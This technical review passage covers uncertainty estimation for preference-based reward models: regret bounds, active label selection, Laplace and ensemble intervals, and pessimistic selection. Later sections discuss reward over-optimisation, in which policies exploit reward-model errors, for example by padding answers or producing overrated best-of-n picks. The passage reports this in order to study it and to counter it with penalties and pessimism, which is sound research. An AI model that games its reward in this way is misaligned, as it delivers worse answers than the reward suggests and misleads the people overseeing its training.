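Their regret bound for Matérn kernels contains two powers of K. Writing b = 2ν/d + 1, where d is the number of coordinates of state and action together, the exponents are

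1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)) and 1 − (b − 1)/(2(b + 1)).

For ν = 2.5 and d = 1, b is 6 and the exponents are 0.70 and 0.64, so the bound grows like K^0.70. Halving the bound on average regret then takes about 10 times as many comparisons. If the state and the action have one coordinate each, then d = 2, the exponent is 0.80, and halving the bound takes about 33 times as many. The exponents are below 1 for every ν and d, so the average regret goes to zero as K grows.

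The bound is also proportional to κ, which makes it uninformative for long trajectories at realistic sample sizes. It assumes a single upper limit on all the kernel's eigenfunctions, an assumption that Janz and colleagues said nobody had verified for Matérn kernels. The main text reports no experiments.

### Choosing prompts and answers for language models

Regret is a sensible measure when users see both options. But a developer who pays annotators loses only the price of a label when both answers are poor, and cares about the quality of the final model. The developer chooses the prompt as well as the two answers.

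Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose both. They estimate each answer's Borda score, its chance of beating a random answer to the same prompt, with an interval around it. Their rule picks the prompt with the largest gap

(highest upper end among its answers) − (highest lower end among its answers).

The gap between the highest upper end and the highest lower end among a prompt's answers limits how much the model could lose by picking the answer with the highest lower end. Suppose one prompt's two answers have intervals of 0.70–0.75 and 0.10–0.60. The second answer's score is very uncertain, but it cannot be the better answer, and the gap is only 0.05. Another prompt's answers have intervals of 0.50–0.65 and 0.45–0.70. The gap there is 0.20, so a label is more useful, even though neither interval is as wide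 as 0.10–0.60.

For the chosen prompt, the annotator compares the answer with the highest upper confidence bound against a random one. After T labels, the final policy picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound found at any stage. Its loss on the worst prompt is at most of order L₁γ/√T, where L₁ is the constant relating gaps in reward to gaps in Borda scores.

Mehta and colleagues first tested the rule on 10 random reward functions, with one-dimensional prompts and answers and up to 500 comparisons each. The rule gave lower median and maximum regret across prompts than either choosing everything at random or using upper confidence bounds to choose only the answers.

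Instead of using a kernel, the version for language models trains the language model directly on the preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The opposing responses come from an earlier version of the model, because random text would lose every comparison. The method estimates uncertainty with dropout, running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. The paper's printed formula for this variation omits the subtraction of the mean, so code that followed it would treat improbable words as uncertain even when all the runs gave the same probabilities. The resulting intervals have no proven coverage, so the guarantee above does not apply to them.

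The experiments cover eight combinations of three models (GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B) and four data sets. GPT-4o-mini, not people, supplied the preference labels, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers beat its answers from before preference training. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first answer.

On three of the data sets, choosing prompts by the gap gave higher win rates than choosing them at random, mainly late in training. Mehta and colleagues report an improvement of over 13% in the best cases. On the fourth, a set of quiz questions, they measured how often the model declined to answer when it would have been wrong. It did so more often when prompts were chosen by the gap, but it rarely declined under either method.

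They describe the results as noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few repetitions. They also compare win rates at the same number of labels, so a developer cannot tell how many labels active selection would save.

In the kernel model, the number of labels saved by choosing the most uncertain pair depends partly on how rare some kinds of pair are. Suppose 90% of the candidate pairs differ only in tone and 10% only in accuracy, and that a label about tone gives no information about accuracy. Within each group, all pairs are equivalent and start with σ = 1. With λκ = 9.52, lowering σ to 0.1 takes 943 labels per group. Always choosing the pair with the largest σ therefore takes 1,886 labels in total. Choosing at random takes about 9,400, because only one label in ten concerns accuracy.

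Active selection saves 80% of the labels in this example, but it would save almost nothing if the two groups were equally common. The saving also matters less if users rarely see the second kind of pair. A developer can estimate the saving before paying for any labels, because σ depends only on which pairs annotators compare.

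## Can the intervals be computed for large neural reward models?

With n comparisons, an exact kernel method stores the pair-kernel value for every two of them and solves a system of n equations, so memory grows as n² and time as n³. The table assumes eight bytes per entry, n³/3 operations to solve the system, and a graphics processor that does ten trillion operations a second.

| Comparisons | Memory | Operations | Time |
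|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 3 × 10^8 | under a millisecond |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 3 × 10^14 | 33 seconds |
| 1.7 million | 23 TB | 1.6 × 10^18 | 2 days |

The fit requires several such solutions, one per Newton step, but σ requires only one because it does not depend on the labels. The three training sets in *RewardUQ* contain between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, so their matrices would take up 31 to 600 GB, which is demanding but possible.

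It is also possible to avoid storing the whole matrix. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, say that exact methods are usually limited to about ten thousand points. They fitted more than a million in under two hours by splitting the matrix across several graphics processors and using it only for multiplication. Their observations were numbers rather than comparisons, but gradient descent on the logistic loss uses the same kind of multiplication.

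### Approximating the kernel

The Nyström method picks m of the n comparisons, called inducing points, and represents each of the others by its kernel values with those m. The problem becomes linear regression with m features, which requires on the order of nm² operations.

Done naively, this approximation makes the model overconfident. Suppose annotators have compared A with B ten times, as in the running example, and (A, B) is the only inducing point. The kernel value between (B, C) and (A, B) is only −0.06, so the approximation loses almost all of the feature vector for (B, C). The σ for (B, C) is then 0.04 instead of 1.00, although nobody has compared B with C. Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching*, call this *variance starvation* and avoid it by keeping the exact k(z, z) in the formula for σ² and approximating only the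 data-dependent term subtracted from it. In the example, this restores the correct value of 1.00.

They also choose inducing points at random, favouring those with a large σ, and prove that the approximate σ is then accurate. Their guarantee for the whole method assumes numerical observations, but the result about σ also holds for comparisons, because σ has the same formula with the pair kernel and the penalty λκ. If we fit the labels exactly and approximate only σ, the confidence bound still holds with a somewhat larger multiplier.

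How much this saves depends on the information gain γ. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (2026) puts the required number of inducing points at order γ log T for T observations. Ignoring constants, γ is about 21,000 for a Matérn kernel on 32-dimensional embeddings with 100,000 comparisons, so γ log T exceeds the number of comparisons. Problems that are hard to learn because they have many directions are therefore also hard to compress.

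A cruder shortcut, which needs no new proof, is to compute σ from a subset of the comparisons. Extra data never raise σ, so using a subset can only widen the interval, provided that the fit and γ are still based on all the comparisons. Using a representative 10,000 out of 100,000 comparisons cuts the memory from 80 GB to 0.8 GB and makes σ at most about three times as large.

Random Fourier features map each input to D cosines of random frequency, whose inner products approximate the kernel. The model then has only D directions, so once the comparisons cover all of them, σ is small everywhere, even far from the data. Calandriello and colleagues point to a version with a carefully chosen grid of frequencies that does have a guarantee, but the number of features it needs grows exponentially with the input dimension. Even with two frequencies per dimension, a 32-dimensional embedding would need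 four billion features.

### Using the last layer of a frozen language model

The most practical route is to leave the language model unchanged and use the numbers that its last layer produces for an answer as the feature vector φ(x). The reward is then linear, f(x) = w·φ(x), and only w has to be learned. With ψᵢ = φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ') for each past comparison and ψ = φ(x) − φ(x') for the pair in question,

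H = λI + Σ wᵢψᵢψᵢᵀ and u(x, x') = √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ).

The number u is the length of the feature difference, measured so that directions with many past comparisons count for little. If every weight wᵢ is 1/κ, then √λ·u equals the σ of the confidence bound. If the weights are the link derivatives at the fitted differences, u is the standard deviation from the Laplace approximation.

The size of H depends on the number of features, not the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features, a common size for a language model of about 8 billion parameters, H has 17 million entries and takes up 67 MB in single precision. Updating the inverse of H with a new comparison, or computing u for a new pair, takes roughly 17 million multiplications, well under 1% of the number the language model needs to process one token.

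Exact Laplace weights change whenever w does, so H has to be recomputed after each refit. *RewardUQ* avoids this by setting every weight to 1. The link derivative is at most 1/4, so a weight of 1 treats each label as at least four times as informative as it is. Where the data outweigh the penalty, u is at most half the Laplace standard deviation. A constant weight of 1/4 would take no more computation than a weight of 1, and 1/κ is the constant that the confidence proof supports.

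*RewardUQ* also computes u for each answer separately and adds the two half-widths to get an interval for the difference. This brings back the problem of the arbitrary zero. Suppose two answers have features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), where the first number reflects the prompt they share. Comparisons give no information about the weight on the first number because that number cancels in every difference. After 10,000 comparisons of such evenly matched pairs, with λ = 1, each answer has a u of 1.00, so the sum is 2.00, while the u of the pair is only 0.02.

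### What d log T means with thousands of features

For a linear kernel, γ grows like d log T. With d = 4,096, λκ = 9.52 and 100,000 comparisons, the more exact bound from earlier gives a γ of about 5,000. Even the quarter-width anytime interval is then useless, because its guaranteed half-width is about 40 and probabilities only range from 0 to 1.

If annotators always compare the pair with the largest σ, guaranteeing a half-width of 0.1 takes about a trillion comparisons. If the proof of the fixed-design formula can be repaired, the formula would require 70 million to guarantee that half-width for one pair at a time.

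These figures assume that the data spread over all 4,096 directions, but real features often vary mostly along far fewer. A developer can check this by computing the log-determinant of the actual comparisons, which may also replace γ in the anytime bound.

The Laplace interval is much narrower. The values of wᵢu² over the compared pairs add up to at most d, so with 100,000 comparisons they average at most 0.041. For an evenly matched pair, a value of 0.041 gives a u of about 0.40 and a 95% interval of 31% to 69% for the win probability. This interval is informative, but it is Bayesian and relies on the prior.

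### When different answers get nearly the same features

A frozen language model may give nearly identical features to two answers that annotators would easily tell apart, such as two calculations that differ in one digit. Then ψ is close to zero, and so is u, whatever the data, so the model predicts 50% with a very narrow interval. An unfamiliar answer whose features resemble those of familiar ones also gets a narrow interval.

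*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses SNGP, a method meant to prevent this by limiting how much certain layers can stretch their inputs (spectral normalisation). Each transformer block adds its output to its input, and if the added part changes only slowly as the input changes, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. Different inputs therefore stay apart, though not necessarily by as much as their utilities differ.

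Xu, Lu and colleagues use a model that takes both answers together as input, passes the final features through random cosines, and then computes a slope-weighted matrix like H in one extra pass over the training data. They train it on both orders of each pair because the kernel acts on both answers at once, so the predictions for the two orders may not add up to 100%. On both benchmarks, the model was less accurate on pairs with higher estimated uncertainty. Uncertainty was also higher on the benchmarks than on data from the training source. The estimate therefore ranks pairs usefully, but these tests do not show whether an interval built from it would have the right width.

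### The neural tangent kernel

Kernel theory can also cover a network that trains all its layers, if the network is wide enough. Training then moves each weight so little that the output stays almost linear in the weights. The features of an input are the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, computed before training starts. The inner product of two inputs' features, suitably scaled, is the *neural tangent kernel*.

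Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, use this to prove an anytime bound for networks trained on comparisons. In the notation used here, the error in the utility difference of any pair is at most νσ(x, x') plus a small approximation error, where

ν = √(κ/λ) · √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B + 1/√(λκ).

This closely resembles the kernel bound. The noise term is about twice as large as necessary, because the proof uses a looser limit on label noise than yes-or-no labels require. The effective dimension d̃, which is the log-determinant of I plus the scaled kernel matrix, takes the place of 2γ. Because d̃ covers every pair available in every round, with five options per round it counts ten pairs for each one annotators compare.

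The resulting regret bound is of order κd̃√T. *Neural Logistic Bandits* reduces the factor κ to √κ by weighting each observation by its slope, but its bound is for yes-or-no feedback on single options.

The required width is too large for any real application. Leaving out constants and logarithms, each layer must have at least T^14 neurons, which is 10^42 for T = 1,000 comparisons. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) reduces this to T^6, or 10^18 neurons. It computes uncertainty from the last layer only, which also avoids a matrix over all the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that matrix would have 6 × 10^19 entries.

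Oh and colleagues weight each comparison by the inverse of its estimated label variance, the reverse of the weighting in H. Labels from close matches carry the most information about utility, but this method gives them the least weight, which the paper describes as filtering out noise. If one pair with a utility difference of 5 is compared n times, their matrix gives the estimated difference a standard deviation of about 0.08/√n, while the actual standard error is about 12/√n. The actual error is about 150 times larger for this pair but only 4 times larger for an even match, so a single multiplier cannot correct the estimates for all pairs.

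### When training changes the features

Verma and colleagues' experiments use networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and a fixed multiplier of 1. One of their reward functions averages about 5.6, although the theory assumes rewards between −1 and 1. The networks had lower regret than linear methods, which cannot represent these functions, but the confidence bound does not apply to these networks.

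The experiments also recompute the gradient features of all past comparisons from the trained network. The betting argument behind the bound then no longer holds, because it requires the gambler to place each bet before seeing the label. The bet depends on the pair's features, and features computed after training depend on the label.

The harm can be large in a fine-tuned reward model. Suppose training makes the features of all 100,000 compared pairs differ along a single direction, from bad to good. With λ = 1, u is at least 0.006 for any new pair that differs by one unit in that direction, and about 0.006 if the compared pairs are evenly matched. The model seems almost certain because H is computed as if the direction were known in advance, even though training used the same labels to find it.

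A developer can restore the guarantee by training the features on one set of labels, freezing them, and then fitting w on fresh labels. The utility must still be a linear function of the frozen features, with a known norm bound. Mehta and colleagues can't do this because they train the whole language model directly on preferences. They chose dropout partly because of memory limits, but the last-layer matrix is small, so the changing features would be a harder problem for them than memory.

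### Ensembles, Laplace and reward distributions

The reward models in an ensemble start from different random points, so their predictions should disagree where the data do not determine the answer. The measured spread of these predictions is off by about 35% with five models and about 16% with 20.

An ensemble's spread can miss label noise if all members train on the same labels. Suppose each member estimates only the difference between A and B, starting from a random draw from the prior and paying a penalty for moving away from it. After 10,000 comparisons of two equally good options, with λ = 1, the members differ by about 0.0004, but the Laplace standard deviation is 0.02. The members differ so little because they have all fitted the same noise. Without random starting points in the penalty, linear members trained to the minimum on the same labels would not differ at all, because the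 minimum is unique. Training each member on a different resample of the labels makes the spread reflect label noise again.

The Laplace approximation accounts for label noise, but it usually covers only the last layer, so it ignores uncertainty about the features. An ensemble that fine-tunes the whole network can also reflect that uncertainty.

A third kind of model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each reward. One example is PURM, from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It predicts a win probability by drawing random samples from the normal distribution of the reward difference and averaging their sigmoids. PURM needs a single model with one extra output, whereas an ensemble of five full models takes five times the training and computation.

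The standard deviation in PURM mainly describes label noise rather than a lack of data. A mean reward difference of 2 with no spread and a mean difference of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 2 both predict that the better answer wins 88% of the time, so no number of labels on that pair can distinguish them. The network can distinguish them only through assumptions about how different pairs are related.

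PURM's uncertainty score for an answer is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other answers. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the score rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of label noise should. On five data sets of unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, the score was 48% to 110% higher than on familiar chat. But overlap also rises when the mean rewards are close together, so a model that gives all unfamiliar answers similar mean rewards would show the same increase.

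### Head-to-head results

Sun, Cheng and colleagues compared PURM with a standard reward model and an ensemble of five on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Log-loss is the training loss averaged over pairs, so lower is better.

| Category | Accuracy: standard | Ensemble | PURM | Log-loss: standard | Ensemble | PURM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.151 |
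| Chat Hard | 48.8% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 1.040 | 1.028 | 1.020 |
| Safety | 75.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 0.519 | 0.473 | 0.507 |
| Reasoning | 93.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 0.383 | 0.358 | 0.354 |

The ensemble and PURM are nearly tied. On the hard chat questions, all three models are right about half the time. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a log-loss of 0.693, but their losses are above 1, so they are often confident and wrong. Neither averaging five models nor learning a spread corrects this.

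*RewardUQ* compared four methods in 2026: 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, eight copies of a model fine-tuned with separate LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights), dropout, and a Laplace approximation for a linear last layer. The paper counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Its evaluation score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

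The linear Laplace method had the highest score in most settings, but the 20 small networks did better when trained on the UltraFeedback data. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both frozen-feature methods did much better with features from a reward model already trained on 26 million preference pairs. With features from a general language model, they scored lower than dropout and the fine-tuned ensemble.

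The ranking of methods also depends on the interval multipliers, which *RewardUQ* set to 2 for the small networks and for dropout, and to 0.5 for the Laplace method. A larger multiplier makes fewer predictions count as confident, so a different choice could change the ranking.

Its calibration results are weak evidence that the intervals have the right width. The error measure for bounds groups pairs with similar upper bounds and checks whether their average win rate exceeds the average bound, then does the corresponding check for lower bounds. Intervals from 0 to 1 pass perfectly, and so do zero-width intervals at 50% for every pair, for the reason given earlier.

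*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals on three preference data sets. Selecting the pairs with the lowest uncertainty generally gave more accurate predictions than selecting pairs at random, but the ranking of the methods varied by data set and metric. The paper's own method, UARM, performed best at this selection task.

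## How should a reward model's uncertainty change the way it is used?

Developers usually use a reward model to search for high-scoring answers rather than to judge one pair chosen in advance. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores. In both cases, an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

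### Searching for high scores finds errors

Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good answers, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is about 2.5 too high on average. An interval of ±1.96 around a randomly chosen answer's score contains the true reward 95% of the time, but the same interval around the highest score misses it 92% of the time, because the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

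Selection therefore invalidates a guarantee for one pair fixed in advance, but not one that covers all candidates at once. Covering a short list takes only a slightly larger multiplier. With λ = 1, B = 1 and a 95% guarantee, the fixed-design formula, if it holds, needs a multiplier of 1.30 for one pair and 1.78 for 64 pairs. But a trained language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens, and covering each separately would take a multiplier of 19. The anytime bound covers them all through their features, and its quarter-width version has a multiplier of about 5.2 for 32 linear features and 10,000 comparisons.

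Selecting answers with a reward model can fail even when its average error is small. Suppose the model scores 99% of a language model's answers correctly, all below 1, but gives a score of 1 to the other 1%, which are worthless and should score 0. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.1. Best-of-10 sampling returns a worthless answer about 10% of the time, best-of-100 about 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always.

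In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at most the order of C/n + √n·ε, leaving out logarithms and the range of the rewards. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over the starting model's answers. The coverage C is the ratio of the better policy's probability of writing an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the better policy's answers. A larger n makes the candidates likelier to include a good answer, but also likelier to include a badly overrated one. They also prove that the √n·ε loss does occur in the worst case. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), or about 0.05 for ε = 0.01, whereas the lower limit for any method is of order √C·ε.

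Their own algorithm reaches that limit by capping how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the starting model. Its guarantee does not get worse as n grows. The algorithm needs no uncertainty estimate for individual answers, because it treats an answer as doubtful whenever the starting model rarely produces it. This is a crude substitute for σ, since annotators may have labelled many answers that the starting model rarely produces.

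### A lower bound against a reference answer

Pessimism means ranking options by the lower ends of their intervals instead of by their estimates. For preferences, the lower end has to bound the difference in utility between two options, because comparisons identify only differences. Otherwise, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner knows the trusted option's utility exactly. Deb and colleagues show this by applying the safety test of CLUCB unchanged to comparisons. CLUCB is an algorithm for numerical rewards that explores only when its total reward is provably high enough.

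The remedy is to choose a reference answer x₀, such as the one an existing system would give, and replace it with x only if L(x, x₀), the lower end of the interval for x's chance of beating x₀, is above ½. If the intervals are valid for all pairs at once, every accepted answer beats the reference more often than it loses to it.

In the running example, with A as the reference, this can lead to a different choice than the estimate alone would. Annotators preferred B to A in 180 of 300 comparisons, and C to A in all three of their comparisons. The table uses Laplace intervals, widened to 2.24 standard deviations so that both hold jointly at the 95% level.

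| Option | Comparisons with A | Wins | Predicted chance of beating A | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 300 | 180 | 60% | 54% to 66% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 75% | 34% to 95% |

C has the higher estimate, but a rule based on the lower bound would choose B and reject C. With the theorem's intervals, that rule would accept neither. Even if those intervals were a quarter as wide, B would need roughly 2,300 comparisons with A at the same win rate before the lower end passed 50%. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a similar case, in which the option with the slightly higher estimate is much more uncertain, to argue that standard reward training and DPO both lack pessimism.

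C may still be the best of the three. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as accepting more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates. An optimistic selection rule would choose C for the next comparison because its interval is wide, which is also why a pessimistic rule would not show it to users.

The result also depends on which answer is the reference. With C as the reference, the rule would keep C based on only three labels, because the data haven't shown A or B to be better. A sensible reference is an answer that people already trust and that the data cover well.

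### What the data have to cover

Let x\* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest lower bound. If the intervals are valid, then

P(x̂ beats x₀) ≥ L(x̂, x₀) ≥ L(x\*, x₀) ≥ P(x\* beats x₀) − 2βσ(x\*, x₀).

The loss from choosing x̂ therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best option relative to the reference. If x̂ instead denotes the option with the highest *estimate*, the same argument gives a loss of up to βσ(x\*, x₀) + βσ(x̂, x₀), where σ(x̂, x₀) can be as large as the kernel allows. Choosing pessimistically thus requires good data about only one good answer, rather than about every answer that might have the highest estimate.

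Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved this for language-model policies with linear rewards. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood, put an ellipsoid around the fitted weights, and choose the policy whose worst-case average reward within the ellipsoid is highest. In the notation used here, and with a suitable penalty, the shortfall is at most a constant times

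κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ\* − v)‖.

Σ is the average of ψψᵀ over the compared pairs, φ\* is the best policy's average feature vector over prompts, and v is a reference vector. The last factor is the coverage term. If only one label in 100 involves the feature that separates the best policy from the reference, this factor is 10, and the same guarantee requires 100 times as many labels. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data don't cover the best policy at all, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data do cover.

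Without v, features shared by all the answers to a prompt could make the coverage term arbitrarily large. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Their penalty also applies to the policy's average over prompts, which makes it milder than a penalty on each answer. If the policy is equally uncertain on 100 prompts, in mutually orthogonal directions, this penalty is a tenth of the average of the 100 separate penalties. But the guarantee then covers only average quality across prompts.

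They construct a case with four options in which the plain maximum-likelihood choice loses at least 0.1 in expected reward regardless of the number of labels, n, while the loss of the pessimistic choice falls like 1/√n. This problem can persist in large data sets because some answers may be compared only once. An answer whose utility is 1 below its opponent's still wins 27% of the time. If it wins its only comparison, an unpenalised fit pushes its estimate as high as the norm bound permits, and labels on other answers may not correct this.

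The constant in the bound is unspecified. The theorem for pairs defines κ over only half the possible range of differences, although a later theorem in the same paper uses the full range. Pásztor and colleagues made the same slip. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) extends the approach to best-of-n with a lower bound that is valid only as the number of labels approaches infinity. It too needs coverage only of the best choices.

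Most developers use a simpler method and subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's answers drift away from those of the starting model. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for such penalties. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), however, proves that a single label on a bad option can mislead DPO and several related methods even when the data cover the good options well, and that staying close to the starting model does not make these methods pessimistic enough to prevent this.

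### Penalties during reinforcement learning

These methods try to prevent reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed the problem in 2022 when they trained policies against one reward model and judged them with a stronger one. The training score kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then fell. Coste and colleagues then tried ensembles of reward models, scoring each answer by the members' mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found much the same, but warned that the members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes.

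Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three scores from one formula. Training maximises the average reward minus η times the KL divergence from the starting model. Now let an adversary replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward r with a worse one, at a cost of η times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The worst case is

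−η log E[e^(−r/η)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2η). A very large η gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum.

The formula sets the size of the penalty without any tuning, but that makes it sensitive to errors in σ. If σ is twice too large, the penalty is four times too large. With five ensemble members, sampling error alone puts the variance off by about 71%. The normal formula can also make the penalty much too large when the members' scores fall into separate groups. Suppose eight members score an answer 1, two score it −1, and η is 0.1. The exact worst case is −0.84, but the normal formula gives −2.96, far below any member's score.

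Hahami and colleagues apply the formula to the reward of a single answer, so the reward's arbitrary zero point can produce a large, unjustified penalty. Subtracting each member's score for a reference answer before applying the formula solves this. They report no experiments on language models.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues ran such a test on PURM, the reward model that outputs a mean and a spread. They split their preference data in half, trained PURM on one half and a standard reward model on the other, and used the second model as the "true" reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and from step 100 subtracted a multiple of PURM's uncertainty score from the reward. With a standard reward model, the true reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five models delayed the fall slightly. With PURM, the true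 reward reached a higher peak and began to fall after about 3,000 steps.

So the penalty postponed over-optimisation without stopping it. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the second reward model learned from the same kind of labels as the first. If annotators in both halves favour long answers, both reward models will give high scores to a policy that pads its answers, and no uncertainty penalty can correct this kind of bias.

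Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model instead of subtracting a penalty. Their method, PET, uses no explicit σ. It repeatedly draws 64 answers to a prompt, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and lowers that answer's reward relative to that of a reference policy's answer. A second term in the loss keeps the reward model consistent with the preference labels, so its rewards can fall only where the labels allow.

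They tested PET on summaries of online posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person. Before this training, the figure was 25.6%.

| Reward model used for PPO | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training against the standard reward model severely degrades the policy, and PET prevents this. But PET's gain over ordinary training with a KL penalty is only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding the KL penalty to PET lowers the result by 4.8 points, because the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point (a divergence of 12, compared with 114 without it) and blocks real improvements. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the true reward is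 known because the same model produced the labels and the scores. PET reached 98.3% on this task, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training and 95.0% for DPO, the best of the alternatives.

### Penalties in best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward when selecting among finished answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school maths problems. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the size of its error serves as the uncertainty. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote up to 512 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best n (the number of answers per problem) and then at n = 512.

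| Test set | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises accuracy by 9.6 points at n = 512 and removes most of the decline. The paper also reports a 15.5% gain over the reward model's final accuracy, but this figure appears to come from comparing the penalized method's peak with the reward model's final value. Comparing the final values of both gives a relative gain of 13.4%.

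On the two harder sets, the penalty works best with no reward model at all, so it can't be working by correcting the reward. Used alone, it selects the most typical answer, and typical answers are apparently right more often than the ones this reward model scores highly. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the wrong answer with a high reward also lacked the required format, which may have raised its penalty. A network that predicted the features more accurately led to worse selections, because it predicted them well on unusual answers too. Prediction error is therefore a useful warning sign, but it has no fixed relation to the error in the reward.

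Yu and colleagues consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative in practice. It restrains all departures from the starting model equally, so it rejects better unusual answers along with worse ones. It also struggles to outperform ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, though that comparison is a little unfair because finding the right n requires knowing which answers are correct.

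A gentler option is to pick an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, where choosing from more candidates had also favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. Random selection helped modestly, but no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

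Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and limit n, the number of answers the system samples per prompt. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the average improvement over the starting model for each n on a short list, picks the n with the highest lower bound, and uses n = 1 if no lower bound is positive. This method needs valid bounds for only a few averages rather than for every answer, and it does not require an accurate reward model. However, its bounds do not apply to the answer to any particular prompt.

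### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

Pessimism can reject a good answer because its reward is uncertain. If a better judge is available, the system can send it the uncertain cases instead. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained the SNGP preference model described earlier on about 6,800 pairs, then sent every pair whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. As a control, they sent the same number of pairs chosen at random. Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on the harder RM-Bench. With the judge deciding every pair, accuracy was 92.3% and 88.1%.

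| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

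On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain quarter of the pairs achieves about two-thirds of the gain from sending them all. Achieving the same share on RM-Bench requires sending 44% of the pairs, because the preference model is wrong so often that it also makes errors on pairs it is confident about.

Comparing results at equal numbers of judge calls somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because uncertain pairs are harder and the judge takes longer on them. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, almost exactly as long as sending a random 42.5%. The advantage at equal time is therefore 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points at equal calls.

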